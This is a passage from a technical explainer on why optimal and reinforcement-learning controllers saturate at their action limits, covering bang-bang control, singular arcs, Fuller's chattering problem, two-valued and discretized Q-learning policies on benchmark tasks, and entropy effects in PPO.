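The fuel optimum leaves the motor off for 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds. Nagahara and colleagues prove that, under a condition they call normality, no allowed control can leave it off for longer. Because |a| is at most 1, the fuel used is at most the time the motor is on, and the two are equal for bang-off-bang control. A control that ran the motor for less time would therefore use less fuel than the fuel optimum, which is impossible. This matters where idling is wasteful, and their examples include cars that shut off the engine at a standstill and trains that coast.

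Normality means that |φ| never stays at the threshold λ for any length of time. This condition can fail for the cart. Suppose the cart is one metre short of the mark, rolling towards it at one metre per second, and has two seconds to stop there. It can brake at half force for the full two seconds. It can also brake at full force for half a second, coast for one second, and brake at full force for another half second. Both use one unit of fuel, the least that can remove a speed of one metre per second. *Characterization of maximum hands-off control* (2016) identifies starting states of the double integrator for which normality fails, and gives a numerically computed fuel optimum that lacks the expected idle stretches. *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control* finds a related problem when the system's parameters are uncertain. The action's effects can mask one another across the possible parameters,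 and then the theory no longer guarantees bang-off-bang control, even if every individual system is controllable.

Spacecraft engineers use the passage from quadratic to linear cost to compute minimum-fuel thrust schedules, whose jumps make it hard for numerical solvers to converge. *Particle Swarm Optimization-Based Co-State Initialization for Low-Thrust Minimum-Fuel Trajectory Optimization* (2023) credits Bertrand and Epenoy with the remedy of starting from the smooth minimum-energy problem and gradually shrinking the energy term to zero. *Tightly-Coupled Estimation and Guidance for Robust Low-Thrust Rendezvous via Adaptive Homotopy* (2026) similarly smooths its thrust law with a parameter, and recovers the bang-bang law as that parameter goes to zero.

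### Singular arcs

Intermediate actions can be optimal even when the objective doesn't penalize actions. Suppose a point on a line starts at x = 1 and its velocity is the action, so dx/dt = a. The objective is to minimize ∫x²dt over the next three seconds. The best control moves the point towards zero at full speed, reaches it at t = 1, and keeps it there, so a = −1 for the first second and a = 0 for the other two.

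The Hamiltonian is H = −x² + pa, so φ = p and dp/dt = 2x. During the first second, φ = −(1 − t)² is negative, so the sign rule gives a = −1. From t = 1 onwards, φ is zero, so the point is on a singular arc and the maximum condition doesn't imply that the point should stop.

The missing information comes from the fact that φ *stays* at zero. If so, all its derivatives must be zero as well:

- dφ/dt = 2x = 0, so the point must be at zero.
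- d²φ/dt² = 2a = 0, so the action must be zero.

According to *Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (Zhu, Trélat and Cerf, 2015), the usual method is to differentiate φ until the action appears, then solve for it. The resulting action need not be zero. For example, if the point has to follow a target that moves at 0.3 metres per second, the second derivative of φ is 2(a − 0.3), so the singular action is 0.3. This best action lies well inside the limits even though the action itself is not penalised.

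A familiar example is the Markov-Dubins problem of finding the shortest path for a car that drives at constant speed and has a limited turning rate. Zhu and colleagues summarise the known solution. The car turns as sharply as it can, follows a singular arc by driving straight, and turns as sharply as it can again near the destination.

A stretch with φ = 0 can also be a poor choice, so it needs a further test. When H is a smooth function of the action, the *Legendre condition* requires that H not curve upwards at the chosen action, since otherwise that action would not maximize H. With a penalty of ρa², the curvature is −2ρ and the condition holds strictly. With no penalty on actions, the curvature is zero, which satisfies the condition but does not help decide whether the stretch is optimal. The *generalized Legendre–Clebsch condition* instead concerns how the action enters the derivatives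 of φ. It requires that a brief push away from the singular path, followed by pushes that undo it, not increase the total reward. If the action first appears in the second derivative of φ, its coefficient there must not be negative. In the example above, the coefficient is +2.

The walker from the previous section, with its reward of 3s² + s³, fails this test if it stands still at s = 0, because d²φ/dt² is −6a there. Zhu, Trélat and Cerf (2017) explain in *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* that passing the test is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. A strict version of the test, together with some technical requirements, guarantees that the path is locally optimal for a short time.

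A controller that can only choose +1 or −1 can't follow the singular arc in the line example, but it can alternate around it. At 250 steps a second, the point stays within four millimetres of zero, and the loss is at most 0.000016 per second. Seyde and colleagues note that a bang-bang solution may need infinitely many switches to follow a singular arc, and that this can't happen in their experiments because time advances in finite steps. An agent can still reverse its action at every step, though, and lose almost nothing.

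### Fuller's problem

Suppose the cart has the same objective. It starts at rest at x = −1, and its motor must keep ∫x²dt as small as possible. Resting on the mark is again a singular arc, but the best control reverses infinitely many times before the cart comes to rest there, rather than pushing and then braking once. All the reversals happen in under three seconds. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) cites the original paper, which A. T. Fuller presented at a 1960 congress in Moscow.

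The costate equations are dp₁/dt = 2x and dp₂/dt = −p₁, and φ = p₂. Differentiating φ repeatedly gives −p₁, then −2x, then −2v, and finally

d⁴φ/dt⁴ = −2a.

The action first appears in the fourth derivative of φ. On the singular arc, φ and its first three derivatives are zero. They depend only on the states and costates, which can't jump, so they must also be zero when the cart arrives.

Suppose the cart arrives at time t₁ after a final stretch of constant full force. If that force is a = +1, the fourth derivative of φ is −2, so φ = −(t₁ − t)⁴/12 just before arrival. This is negative, so the sign rule gives a = −1. If the final force is instead a = −1, φ is positive and the sign rule gives a = +1. Both cases are contradictions, so there is no final stretch of constant force, and every push is followed by another reversal.

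This difficulty does not arise for the point on the line. The second derivative of φ there is 2a, so a final stretch with a = −1 gives a negative φ, as the sign rule requires. The *order* of a singular arc is half the number of times φ must be differentiated before the action appears. Zhu and colleagues (2015) state the general result that when the order is two, as in Fuller's problem, the singular action lies strictly inside the limits, and the Legendre–Clebsch condition holds strictly, a stretch at constant full force cannot join the arc directly. The control must instead *chatter*, switching infinitely many times in a finite time.

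The switches can fit into a finite time because each stretch is a smaller copy of the one before. If one divides all times and speeds by some factor and all distances by its square, a path of the cart at full force becomes another such path, and the objective changes only by a constant multiple. The switching curve must survive this rescaling. Zhu and colleagues give it as

x = −ξv|v|, with ξ ≈ 0.4446.

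For the fastest trip the coefficient is ½. The smaller value means that the cart brakes slightly too late to stop on the mark, overshoots, and comes back, overshooting again by less. Working through the arithmetic from x = −1 gives:

| Stretch | Action | Duration (s) | Overshoot during the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.029 | none |
| 2 | −1 | 1.278 | 5.9 cm |
| 3 | +1 | 0.309 | 3.4 mm |
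| 4 | −1 | 0.075 | 0.20 mm |
| 5 | +1 | 0.018 | 0.012 mm |

From the second stretch on, each lasts about 0.242 times as long as the one before. The durations form a geometric series, and the total is about 2.72 seconds.

Braking late helps because the objective integrates the square of the distance. The cart spends less time far from the target, where the square is large, and an overshoot of six centimetres adds little. The chattering control achieves ∫x²dt ≈ 0.7640, only about a third of one percent below the 0.7667 of the minimum-time control, which switches once. Most of the extra switches contribute nothing measurable. At 250 steps a second, the stretch after the sixth switch would already be shorter than one step.

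### How common chattering is

*Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024) recounts that people at first regarded Fuller's problem as an oddity. Kupka later proved that chattering trajectories like those in Fuller's problem are ubiquitous, in the sense that they exist and satisfy the maximum principle once the state space has enough dimensions. The 2017 survey by Zhu and colleagues calls chattering "not rare" and cites examples in astronautics, robotics and economics. *Chattering Phenomenon in Quantum Optimal Control* (2022) adapts a theorem for systems whose dynamics differ slightly from the cart's, in which the optimal control still jumps infinitely many times before the system reaches the target.

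In the example of the car with a limited turning rate, simply having the driver control the angular acceleration instead of the turning rate gives the singular arc order two, and chattering appears. Zhu and colleagues (2015) prove that chattering also occurs in a realistic problem, tilting a rocket in minimum time with parameters from the Ariane 5 launcher. They call this "rather a bad news" for practical use, so they work out starting conditions under which the optimal control doesn't chatter, and otherwise replace the chattering part with a fixed number of constant pieces. In their simulations the results approach the optimum as expected, but they don't prove that this must happen.

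Limits on the state can also cause chattering. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) studies systems like the cart, but with more layers of integration and a cap on some state variables. In one example, the chattering optimum takes 12.6645 time units and another method takes 12.6667, so the gain is again tiny, at less than 0.02%. The paper also notes that a controller running at a finite frequency can track a chattering trajectory with a finite total movement in the action.

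### Limiting how fast the action can change

A real motor can't go from full forward to full reverse in no time, so an engineer might limit the action's rate of change. Write b = da/dt and require |b| ≤ L. The action is now something the controller can only steer gradually, so it joins the position and velocity as a third state variable, and b takes its place as the thing to choose. The new dynamics are

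dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = b.

These are linear in b, which has hard limits and costs nothing, so the sign rule applies to b.

Let the cart start and finish at rest with the motor off, and let L be √2 per second. As long as the action's own limits don't interfere, the fastest trip follows the same pattern as the lift's in the previous section, and b switches after one quarter and three quarters of the trip time T. The peak action is LT/4 and the distance is LT³/32. For a distance of one metre, T is 2√2, or about 2.83 seconds, and the peak action is exactly 1.

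The action follows a triangular wave that touches +1 once and −1 once. With the margin used earlier, |a| ≥ 0.9, it counts as saturated for only 10% of the trip, although its rate is at the limit the whole time. With a tighter rate limit of L = 0.5, the trip takes four seconds and the action never exceeds half force. Near-boundary occupancy is then zero, and a histogram of actions would not show that the control is bang-bang in its rate.

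Limiting how fast the rate can change would only move the extremes to the rate's own rate of change. Removing them requires a cost in the objective that grows faster than linearly, such as ρb², which gives the rate an interior band just as ρa² did for the action. The rate still saturates when its switching function exceeds 2ρL in magnitude.

### Hamilton–Jacobi deep Q-learning

The same effect occurs in a learning algorithm. *Hamilton–Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls* (Kim, Shin and Yang, 2020) describes a way to learn an action-value function Q(s, a) in continuous time. If the agent could switch instantly from any starting action to the best one, Q would have the same value for every a and would be useless for choosing between actions. The method therefore requires |da/dt| ≤ L, so the agent can only change its action gradually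 and Q depends on the action it starts with.

As with the cart, they treat the action as part of the state. Where Q is smooth, it satisfies

βQ = r + ∇ₛQ · ds/dt + L|∇ₐQ|,

where β is the discount rate, ∇ₛQ and ∇ₐQ are the slopes of Q with respect to the state and the action, and r may depend on both. The last term is the most that Q can gain per second through a change of action. The agent achieves it with

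da/dt = L∇ₐQ/|∇ₐQ|.

The slope ∇ₐQ is the marginal value of the current action, so it acts as the switching function for the rate. With one action component, the rate is L or −L. With several, it is a vector of length L that can point in any direction, like the swivelling thruster in the previous section.

The formula also simplifies the algorithm. A deep network estimates Q, and the slope of that estimate determines the next action, so no separate actor network is needed. At each time step of length h, the action moves a distance hL, apart from exploration noise. It moves that far even when the current action is almost perfect, so it may have to move back on the next step. Kim and colleagues call the constant rate a "potential defect" that may make the action oscillate, and compare it to bang-bang solutions.

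They fix this by multiplying the rate by a smoothing factor, for example tanh(|∇ₐQ|/L). When the slope is steep, the factor is close to 1 and the rate stays close to L. When the slope is shallow, the rate is roughly |∇ₐQ|, so the action settles as it approaches the best value. A penalty of b²/2 on the rate b would produce almost the same response, although their objective has no such penalty.

One test of the smoothing used a problem with linear dynamics, 20 state variables and 20 action components, where the reward penalizes the squares of both. The size of the action wobbled persistently without smoothing. Adding it removed the wobble and hardly changed the path of the state. This is a single demonstration, but it fits the line example and Fuller's problem, where rapid reversals have very little effect on the state.

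The limit L also needs tuning. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the agent scored worst at L = 1, and Kim and colleagues believe this limit kept it from changing its action quickly enough. Scores were similar for limits of 10 and above but declined slightly from 20 to 40. They attribute this decline to large and frequent switches that disrupt the learning of Q. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, their agent's actions oscillated less than those of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, but DDPG earned more reward. They suspect that running well in that task requires fast changes of action.

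## Do trained agents saturate because saturation is optimal?

A trained agent has, at most, a network that estimates Q, the expected return from each action. It doesn't solve costate equations, so if the sign rule explains why agents saturate, the rule must be reflected in how Q varies with the action.

### The action value over one short step

Suppose an agent holds the action a for a short time Δt and then follows its policy. During the step it collects a reward of about (r(s) − c(a))Δt, and the state moves by about (f(s) + g(s)a)Δt. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the policy. To first order, the movement changes V by the gradient ∇V times the displacement, and discounting at a rate β takes off βV(s)Δt. Together,

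Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + Δt [r(s) − c(a) + ∇V(s)ᵀ(f(s) + g(s)a) − βV(s)].

The last term doesn't contain the action. The rest of the bracket is the Hamiltonian with ∇V as the costate, since ∇V and the costate both measure how a small change in the state affects the value. When actions are not penalized, the action appears only in φa, where φ = ∇Vᵀg. Q is then almost linear in a, with slope φΔt, and is highest at one of the action limits.

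For the minimum-time cart, V is minus the remaining time. At the start of the one-metre trip, V = −2 and φ = 1. At 100 steps a second, Q is about −2 for a full push forwards, −2.01 for no push and −2.02 for a full push backwards. These values span only 1% of |V|, even though |φ| is at its maximum for the trip.

*Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space* (Doya, 2000) works out this link without dividing time into steps. If V is the optimal value, the bracket is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. It measures how much value an action loses per second. Some algorithms learn this quantity, called the *advantage*, directly. At the start of the cart's trip, the advantage of full reverse is −2.

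The expansion also holds for a bad policy, as long as its V is smooth. From the beginning of training, an update that moves the policy towards actions with higher Q therefore moves it towards the limits, according to the current policy's φ. That φ may have the opposite sign to the optimal φ, in which case the agent saturates for the reason the theory gives, but at the wrong limit.

### From the action cost to the shape of the policy

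With a smooth, convex action cost, the best action inside the limits is the one at which the slope of the cost equals φ. Doya used this to build policies that respect a motor's limits automatically. One chooses an S-shaped function such as tanh, and sets the slope of the cost to κ times its inverse, where κ is the weight of the cost. The best action is then

a* = tanh(φ/κ).

If φ = 0.05, this gives 46% of full force when κ = 0.1 and 99.99% when κ = 0.01. As κ goes to zero, the curve approaches the sign rule.

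Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2019) reverse the construction in *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints*. They start with any increasing curve that maps φ to an action, then invert and integrate it to get the cost for which that curve is optimal. A straight line gives a quadratic cost, and a jump from −1 to +1 gives no cost inside the limits. Their method trains a network to represent V and computes the policy from its gradient, so it needs no actor but requires known dynamics.

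An agent that mostly saturates but takes smaller actions when φ is small could therefore be optimal for an objective with a small action cost, and close to optimal for one with no action cost. It would be hard to tell from the actions alone which objective the agent was optimizing.

### Where the approximation can fail

Real agents act in discrete steps, so the next term in the expansion matters where φ is close to zero. That term is proportional to Δt² and can contain a². In the previous section's example, the action is the velocity of a point on a line. Suppose the reward depends on the point's position at the end of each step. At 100 steps a second, the point moves one centimetre per step at full speed. If it is 2.5 millimetres from zero, the best action is a quarter of full speed, which lands it on zero. Outside a narrow band of such states, the limits are still best. Seyde and colleagues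 add that a standard discrete-time version of the maximum principle requires a convex set of actions, and the two limits alone don't form one. They argue that the tasks in their experiments, which run at 40 to 100 steps a second, are close enough to continuous time.

Random disturbances barely affect the argument if they don't depend on the action, because they add no term containing a. If a motor's noise grows with the force it applies, the expansion gains a term in a². Where V curves downwards, this term acts like an action cost and can make a gentler push better.

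Contacts are a more serious problem for walking robots. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity can change abruptly within one step. V can also have a kink where a slightly weaker push makes the robot trip, so there is no single gradient there to use as the costate.

Finally, the agent has only an estimate of Q. In the cart example, a 1% error in Q is as large as the entire difference in Q between full forward and full reverse, so the slope of a fairly accurate critic can still have the wrong sign. The preferred action then jumps to the opposite limit. We should therefore expect saturation whether the critic is accurate or misleading.

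### Agents that can only choose the limits

Seyde and colleagues tested whether agents need any action values other than the limits. They replaced the Gaussian policy in standard algorithms with a Bernoulli policy. For each action component, the network outputs the probability of +1, and the agent randomly picks +1 or −1 according to that probability.

They made this change in PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2. DreamerV2 learns a model of its environment from camera images and trains its policy on the model's predictions. They used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cartpole Swingup, a version of it with sparse rewards, Cheetah Run, Dog Walk, Finger Spin, Humanoid Walk, Quadruped Run and Walker Walk. Cartpole Swingup and Humanoid Walk penalize a², and the other six have no action penalty.

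The two-valued policies generally earned about as much as the Gaussian ones, and sometimes more. Seyde and colleagues published these results as learning curves, averaged over four training runs. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) reports figures for two-valued MPO agents trained for a million steps. They reached a mean return of 967 on Walker Walk and 738 on Walker Run, where the maximum is 1,000. The paper has no Gaussian agents for comparison, so these figures show how well a two-valued policy can perform, but not whether a Gaussian policy would have earned more.

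There were exceptions in the 2021 experiments:

- On Cartpole Swingup, the two-valued agents swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept paying the action cost because they couldn't choose a small push.
- SAC did worse with two-valued policies on the Cartpole tasks. Seyde and colleagues attribute this to its randomness bonus, which works on a different scale for a coin than for a Gaussian, and to policies that settled too early.
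- DreamerV2 did poorly on Finger Spin with two-valued actions. Its Gaussian version already had some trouble there, and they suspect that extreme inputs made the model harder to learn.

Only the Cartpole Swingup failure follows from the theory, because a quadratic cost makes small actions optimal when φ is small. The other two failures seem to come from the learning algorithms.

The action histograms described earlier came from ordinary Gaussian MPO agents. Actions piled up at the limits most clearly on Finger, Walker and Quadruped, none of which has an action cost. On Cartpole Swingup, the agent used the limits to swing the pole up and switched to actions near zero to balance it. This is roughly what the clipped rule a* = φ/(2ρ) predicts, where ρ is the weight of the quadratic cost. On Humanoid Walk, the amount of saturation differed between joints and between training runs. Since the runs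 shared the same task and reward, the optimum alone can't explain the variation between runs, unless several very different policies are about equally good.

### Copying a Gaussian agent with a two-valued one

Two-valued policies might score well only because their large actions explore more of the environment during training, which could make up for a cruder final policy. To separate these effects, Seyde and colleagues trained student policies to imitate a teacher, a fully trained Gaussian MPO agent, so the students did not have to discover good behavior themselves. Each student acted in the environment and learned to reproduce the action the teacher would have chosen. For two-valued students, the researchers rounded the teacher's actions to the limits of the action range.

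The two-valued students did about as well as Gaussian students on every task except Humanoid. The teacher may already have acted at the limits, so that rounding changed little, or rounding may have changed many actions without hurting performance much. The cloning scores fit both explanations, but the histograms favour the first on Finger, Walker and Quadruped. The exception suggests that some of the teacher's intermediate actions mattered on Humanoid.

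### Changed bodies and bad sensors

Engineers worry that bang-bang control will overshoot when sensors are slow or inaccurate. Seyde and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped tasks. They trained agents from scratch with different masses, body shapes, and friction or damping, and they took agents trained under ideal conditions and degraded their sensing or slowed their control:

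| Disturbance | Setting |
|---|---|
| Lower control rate | 10% of normal for Cartpole, 20% for Walker, 25% for Quadruped |
| Stuck sensors | 5% probability, each time for 5 steps |
| Sensors reading zero | 5% probability, each time for 5 steps |
| Delayed observations | 6 steps |
| Noisy observations | standard deviation 0.3 |

Two-valued and Gaussian agents performed similarly in both kinds of test, which counts against the idea that restricting an agent to the limits makes it fragile. But on Walker and Quadruped, the Gaussian agents also used the limits most of the time. The comparison there is largely between two saturated controllers, so it provides little evidence about how a smooth controller would have performed.

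### Good scores and optimal actions

These experiments are relevant to three different claims: that two-valued policies score about as well as Gaussian ones, that ordinary agents' actions drift to the limits, and that acting at the limits is optimal.

There is strong evidence that two-valued policies score about as well as ordinary ones on these benchmarks. It covers four quite different algorithms, and later work on Q-learning found the same with a fifth. There is also good evidence that ordinary agents drift to the action limits on several tasks without action penalties, although the histograms cover only MPO.

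It is much harder to establish that acting at the limits is optimal, because nobody has computed the optimal policy for a simulated dog. If a two-valued agent matches a Gaussian agent, both might still be suboptimal. Success with extreme actions is also weak evidence that they are optimal, since by LaSalle's principle they can often reach the same states as moderate ones.

No policy can earn more than 1,000 on Walker Walk, so the two-valued agents' mean return of 967 was at most 33 points below the optimum. Some policy that uses only the action limits is therefore close to optimal on that task, though policies that use moderate actions might be just as good. This argument is weak on tasks such as Walker Run, where the best agents score far below 1,000.

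The best direct evidence comes from a pendulum task simple enough that Seyde and colleagues could compute the optimal policy numerically. Without a penalty on actions, the optimal policy was bang-bang, and both the two-valued and the Gaussian agents learned policies close to it. So a Gaussian agent can saturate because saturation is optimal. But the pendulum has one joint and no contact with the ground, so this result doesn't establish whether the same explanation holds for a running quadruped.

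### Does the benchmark require extremes or merely tolerate them?

The scores might also be good because the body smooths abrupt inputs. In that case, bang-bang control would work for the task without being necessary.

If the cart's one-newton motor pushes back and forth in a sine wave once a second, the cart moves about 2.5 centimetres to either side. At 50 cycles a second, the fastest alternation possible with 100 steps a second, it moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. Force changes velocity, which then changes position, and each of these two steps reduces the size of the oscillation in proportion to its frequency, so the movement is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency.

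This kind of tolerance can coexist with the sign rule. During a swing-up or a sprint, the best action may be full force in one direction for many steps. While the robot holds a pose, φ may stay close to zero, and then alternating rapidly between the limits works almost as well as a steady push with the same average force. The histograms can't distinguish these cases because they ignore the order of the actions.

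Retraining agents with the motors capped at 80% of their normal force could test whether the extremes are needed. For the cart, this cap lengthens the fastest trip from 2 to about 2.24 seconds. A comparable drop in return on Walker Run would show that agents benefit from the extra force, while an unchanged return would show that the extra force is unnecessary but not penalized. One can also remove some of the smoothing by letting the agent command velocities or positions instead of forces, and research on action grids has produced some evidence of this kind.

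### Q-learning with two or three actions per joint

The success of two-valued policies suggested that an agent can perform well with a coarse set of actions, although Doya had argued in 2000 that such a set makes control jerky and so leads to poor performance. That success also made Q-learning attractive. Q-learning is simpler because it has no actor. The agent estimates Q for every action on a finite list and, apart from occasional random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate.

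The obstacle is the length of the list. With three choices for each of the dog's 38 action components, there are about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, avoid this with Decoupled Q-Networks (DecQN), which represent Q as an average over the M action components:

Q(s, a) = (1/M) Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ).

The network now outputs 38 × 3 = 114 numbers, and the agent can choose the best value for each component separately. Every Qⱼ still depends on the state of the whole robot. The idea comes from research on cooperating agents, with each motor treated as one agent.

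The short-step expansion also helps explain why this works. With several free actions, the action-dependent part of the Hamiltonian is Σⱼ φⱼaⱼ, which has no products between different motors. If action costs are also separate for each motor, Q has the decoupled form except for terms of order Δt². Joints interact mainly through the state, which is an input to every Qⱼ.

An experiment with a small game fits this explanation. Two players each chose an acceleration of −1, 0 or +1 along one axis for a point mass. They scored well if both chose −1 or both chose +1, and badly if they chose opposite extremes. When the penalty was high, DecQN couldn't reliably coordinate the players in a one-step game, but it could in a 1,000-step game because both players observed the velocity and used it to agree on a direction.

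DecQN, choosing only among −1, 0 and +1 for each action component, was competitive on Control Suite and MetaWorld tasks with D4PG and DMPO, descendants of DDPG and MPO that choose continuous actions. Across ten training runs per task, this was true even for the dog, which has 38 action components. When DecQN learned from camera images and could choose only −1 or +1, it was competitive on several tasks but weaker on Humanoid. Increasing the choices from 3 to 21 per component also gave highly competitive results, so the finer grid wasn't necessary on the tasks in that comparison.

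DecQN has no Gaussian to clip and no tanh, so its success with extreme actions can't depend on either. But this success isn't evidence that agents drift to the limits, because the two- and three-valued versions had at most one other value to choose in each action dimension. How often the 21-valued agent chose the limits would be better evidence than its return.

For a simulated Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, Seyde and colleagues let the agent choose among 31 target angles per joint, and a separate controller produced the torques to reach them. An agent limited to the two extreme angles could only move each joint toward one end of its range or the other. With 31 choices, the robot followed commanded paths about as well as with PPO.

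### Where finer actions helped

A fine grid allows precise control, but it gives the agent more options to try early in training. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds actions as training proceeds. The agent starts with only the two limits of each action component and moves to 3, 5 and finally 9 evenly spaced values, either on a fixed schedule or when its returns stop improving. The network has outputs for all 9 from the start, so its estimates for actions added later build on what the shared layers have already learned.

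When 0.1 or 0.5 times Σaⱼ² was subtracted from the reward on Control Suite tasks, an agent whose set of action values grew during training ended with higher returns than one restricted to the limits. It also explored better than one that started with nine values. The theory predicts the improvement over the limits. When an agent can choose only −1 or +1 for each action component, every action has the same penalty, so the penalty can't influence its choice. For a humanoid with 21 action components, the 0.1 coefficient gives a penalty of 2.1 per step, more than the maximum task reward of 1. A nine-valued grid includes zero and small pushes, so the agent can avoid most of this penalty.

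Finer actions also helped on MetaWorld, where the agent manipulates objects by commanding velocities for a simulated robot arm. The growing agent did badly with only extreme actions and improved once it had finer ones. Another version, which grew from 9 to 65 values, could outperform a fixed grid of nine. Seyde and colleagues explain that a body often filters bang-bang forces well enough, but velocity commands need more precision.

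If they are right, this supports the view that smoothing accounts for much of the success of bang-bang control. Velocity commands can also be control-affine, as in the line example, so linearity alone doesn't make two values sufficient. An arm that must hold still at a target is on a singular arc, and alternating velocities move it much further than alternating forces do. A sinusoidal velocity between +1 and −1 metre per second at 50 cycles a second moves a point about 3 millimetres to either side, about 300 times as far as the one-newton force moves the cart.

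But these MetaWorld tasks also subtracted 0.5 times Σaⱼ² from the reward, which by itself makes small actions better. The 2022 DecQN agent did well on MetaWorld tasks without this penalty, using only three values per action component. One would have to vary the velocity commands and the penalty separately to find out which made finer actions useful.

Growing the grid also worked on MyoSuite, a set of simulated bodies driven by muscles, with 39 action components and up to 65 values for each. For these tasks, the agent needed a larger network and a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 to avoid overestimating Q.

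*Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refines the action within each decision instead of over the course of training. Its agent divides the action range into a few intervals, picks one, and repeats the process inside it. With three intervals and three levels, it can distinguish 27 actions while comparing only nine values per component. Nooranbakht and colleagues point out that an early mistake can't be undone, because later levels search only inside the chosen interval.

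### Selective Growing Q-Networks

Nooranbakht and colleagues tried to put the finer actions only where they would help. Their agent starts with −1, 0 and +1, adds neighbours of actions that have a high average Q, and removes actions with a low one. They compared it with earlier methods on eight Control Suite tasks, usually with seven training runs each. These are the mean returns over the last 100 training episodes:

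| Task | Two-valued PPO | Two-valued MPO | Growing Q-Networks, 2 to 9 values | SGQN, 3 to 9 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 515 | 648 | 603 | 788 |
| Fish Swim | 193 | 485 | 561 | 715 |
| Hopper Hop | 27 | 203 | 174 | 257 |
| Quadruped Walk | 396 | 812 | 739 | 924 |
| Reacher Easy | 754 | 959 | 966 | 962 |
| Reacher Hard | no data | 943 | 953 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 258 | 738 | 585 | 713 |
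| Walker Walk | 548 | 967 | 948 | 957 |

SGQN leads on four tasks, but the table doesn't show that finer actions are the reason. Two-valued MPO beats it on both Walker tasks. SGQN also updates its network once per environment step, while the version of Growing Q-Networks it was compared with updates once every eight steps. Two-valued PPO and two-valued MPO have the same actions available, yet their scores often differ more than those of two-valued MPO and SGQN. The DecQN runs, which used a fixed grid of three values, scored below every method in the table on every task, mostly by a wide margin, and reached only 389 on Walker Walk. These runs weren't tuned and their low scores weren't investigated, so they are poor evidence against coarse grids.

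The agent was supposed to add neighbours only to actions whose average Q was above 85% of the best, but nearly every action met this threshold, so the grid grew as if there were no selection. Average Q typically varied by only 0.5% to 2.9% across the nine actions of a component, depending on the task. Removing actions changed the return by at most 1.1%.

The short-step expansion predicts a small spread in Q across actions, because one action lasts only a short time while Q adds up rewards over many steps. In the cart example, the spread was 1%. Nooranbakht and colleagues instead attribute their small spread to averaging each action's Q over many states, because differences between states are much larger than differences between actions. Averaging would also cancel the slope of Q if +1 is better in some states and −1 in others. To check how much the step length contributes, one could measure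 the spread within single states and then halve the step, which should roughly halve the spread.

A small spread in Q-values affects exploration. Returns fell by 23% to 100% when mostly greedy choices were replaced with a softmax rule, which picks actions with probabilities that depend on their Q-values. With values so close together, softmax picks almost at random unless its settings make it very sensitive to small differences, and those settings had not been tuned separately.

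Starting with all nine values gave average returns similar to those from a coarse start on Fish Swim and Hopper Hop. The average fell from 927 to 818 on Quadruped Walk and from 713 to 684 on Walker Run, because a few training runs did badly while the rest came close to the usual score. A coarse start therefore seems to make learning more reliable. The experiments didn't include SGQN with its grid fixed at three values, so they don't show whether it ever needed the other six.

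## Saturation caused by the learning algorithm

Seyde and colleagues' pendulum agents saturated because saturation was optimal. Agents can also saturate on tasks where it isn't optimal, because of how training turns an unbounded Gaussian into a bounded action. Changing the training method while keeping the task and reward fixed separates the two explanations, since the optimal policy stays the same and any change in saturation comes from the method.

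### Large means and large noise

A clipped Gaussian policy can saturate because its mean μ is large or because its noise σ is large. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, about 95% of actions land exactly on +1. With μ = 0 and σ = 3, about 74% land on a limit, split evenly between −1 and +1. Only the first agent's saturation could be an instance of the sign rule, because that agent pushes steadily in one direction, while the second picks a direction at random at every step.

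He and colleagues found both large means and large noise in an agent they trained with PPO to imitate a recording of a person walking. The agent controls MyoLeg, a simulated skeleton driven by 80 muscles, each of which takes a command between 0 and 1. 89% of the agent's commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with about 10% when 14 motors drove the same skeleton.

They first suspected the muscles, which respond to commands with a delay and have different time constants for activating and deactivating. But removing the delay still left 87% of commands near a limit, and making the time constants equal left 89%.

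They then took the states that the trained agent had visited and recalculated its actions in those same states with the noise removed, the mean moved to the centre of the range, or both:

| Policy, on the same states | Near-boundary occupancy |
|---|---|
| Learned mean, learned noise | 89.1% |
| Learned mean, no noise | 83.8% |
| Centred mean, learned noise | 77.5% |
| Centred mean, no noise | 0% |

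Either the means or the noise alone would have saturated most commands. A typical σ was about 2.2, more than twice the width of the allowed range. About 82% of the means were outside that range, so reducing the noise would barely have helped.

The task doesn't require this much saturation. An agent with a different action distribution earned a slightly higher return with only 15% of its commands near a limit.

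### Entropy before and after squashing

PPO implementations often add a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring. It is common to calculate the entropy of u, before the limits come in. For one component of a Gaussian, this is

H(u) = log σ + ½ log(2πe).

The mean μ does not appear in this formula, because shifting a bell curve doesn't change its spread. The bonus therefore has zero gradient with respect to μ, however far μ is outside the limits. The slope of H(u) with respect to log σ is always 1, so the bonus rewards extra noise even when it only sends more samples to the limits.

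The alternative is to measure the entropy of the action the agent actually executes, a = tanh(u). Near a given u, the hyperbolic tangent shrinks distances by the factor 1 − tanh²u. The entropy changes by the average logarithm of that factor:

H(a) = H(u) + E[log(1 − tanh²u)].

The derivative of log(1 − tanh²u) with respect to u is −2 tanh u. Raising μ raises every sample u by the same amount, so

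∂H(a)/∂μ = −2E[tanh u].

The average of tanh u has the same sign as μ, so the entropy rises as μ moves towards zero, and the bonus pulls μ in that direction. The entropy is lower when μ is far from zero because tanh squeezes the samples against one limit, where they all produce nearly the same action.

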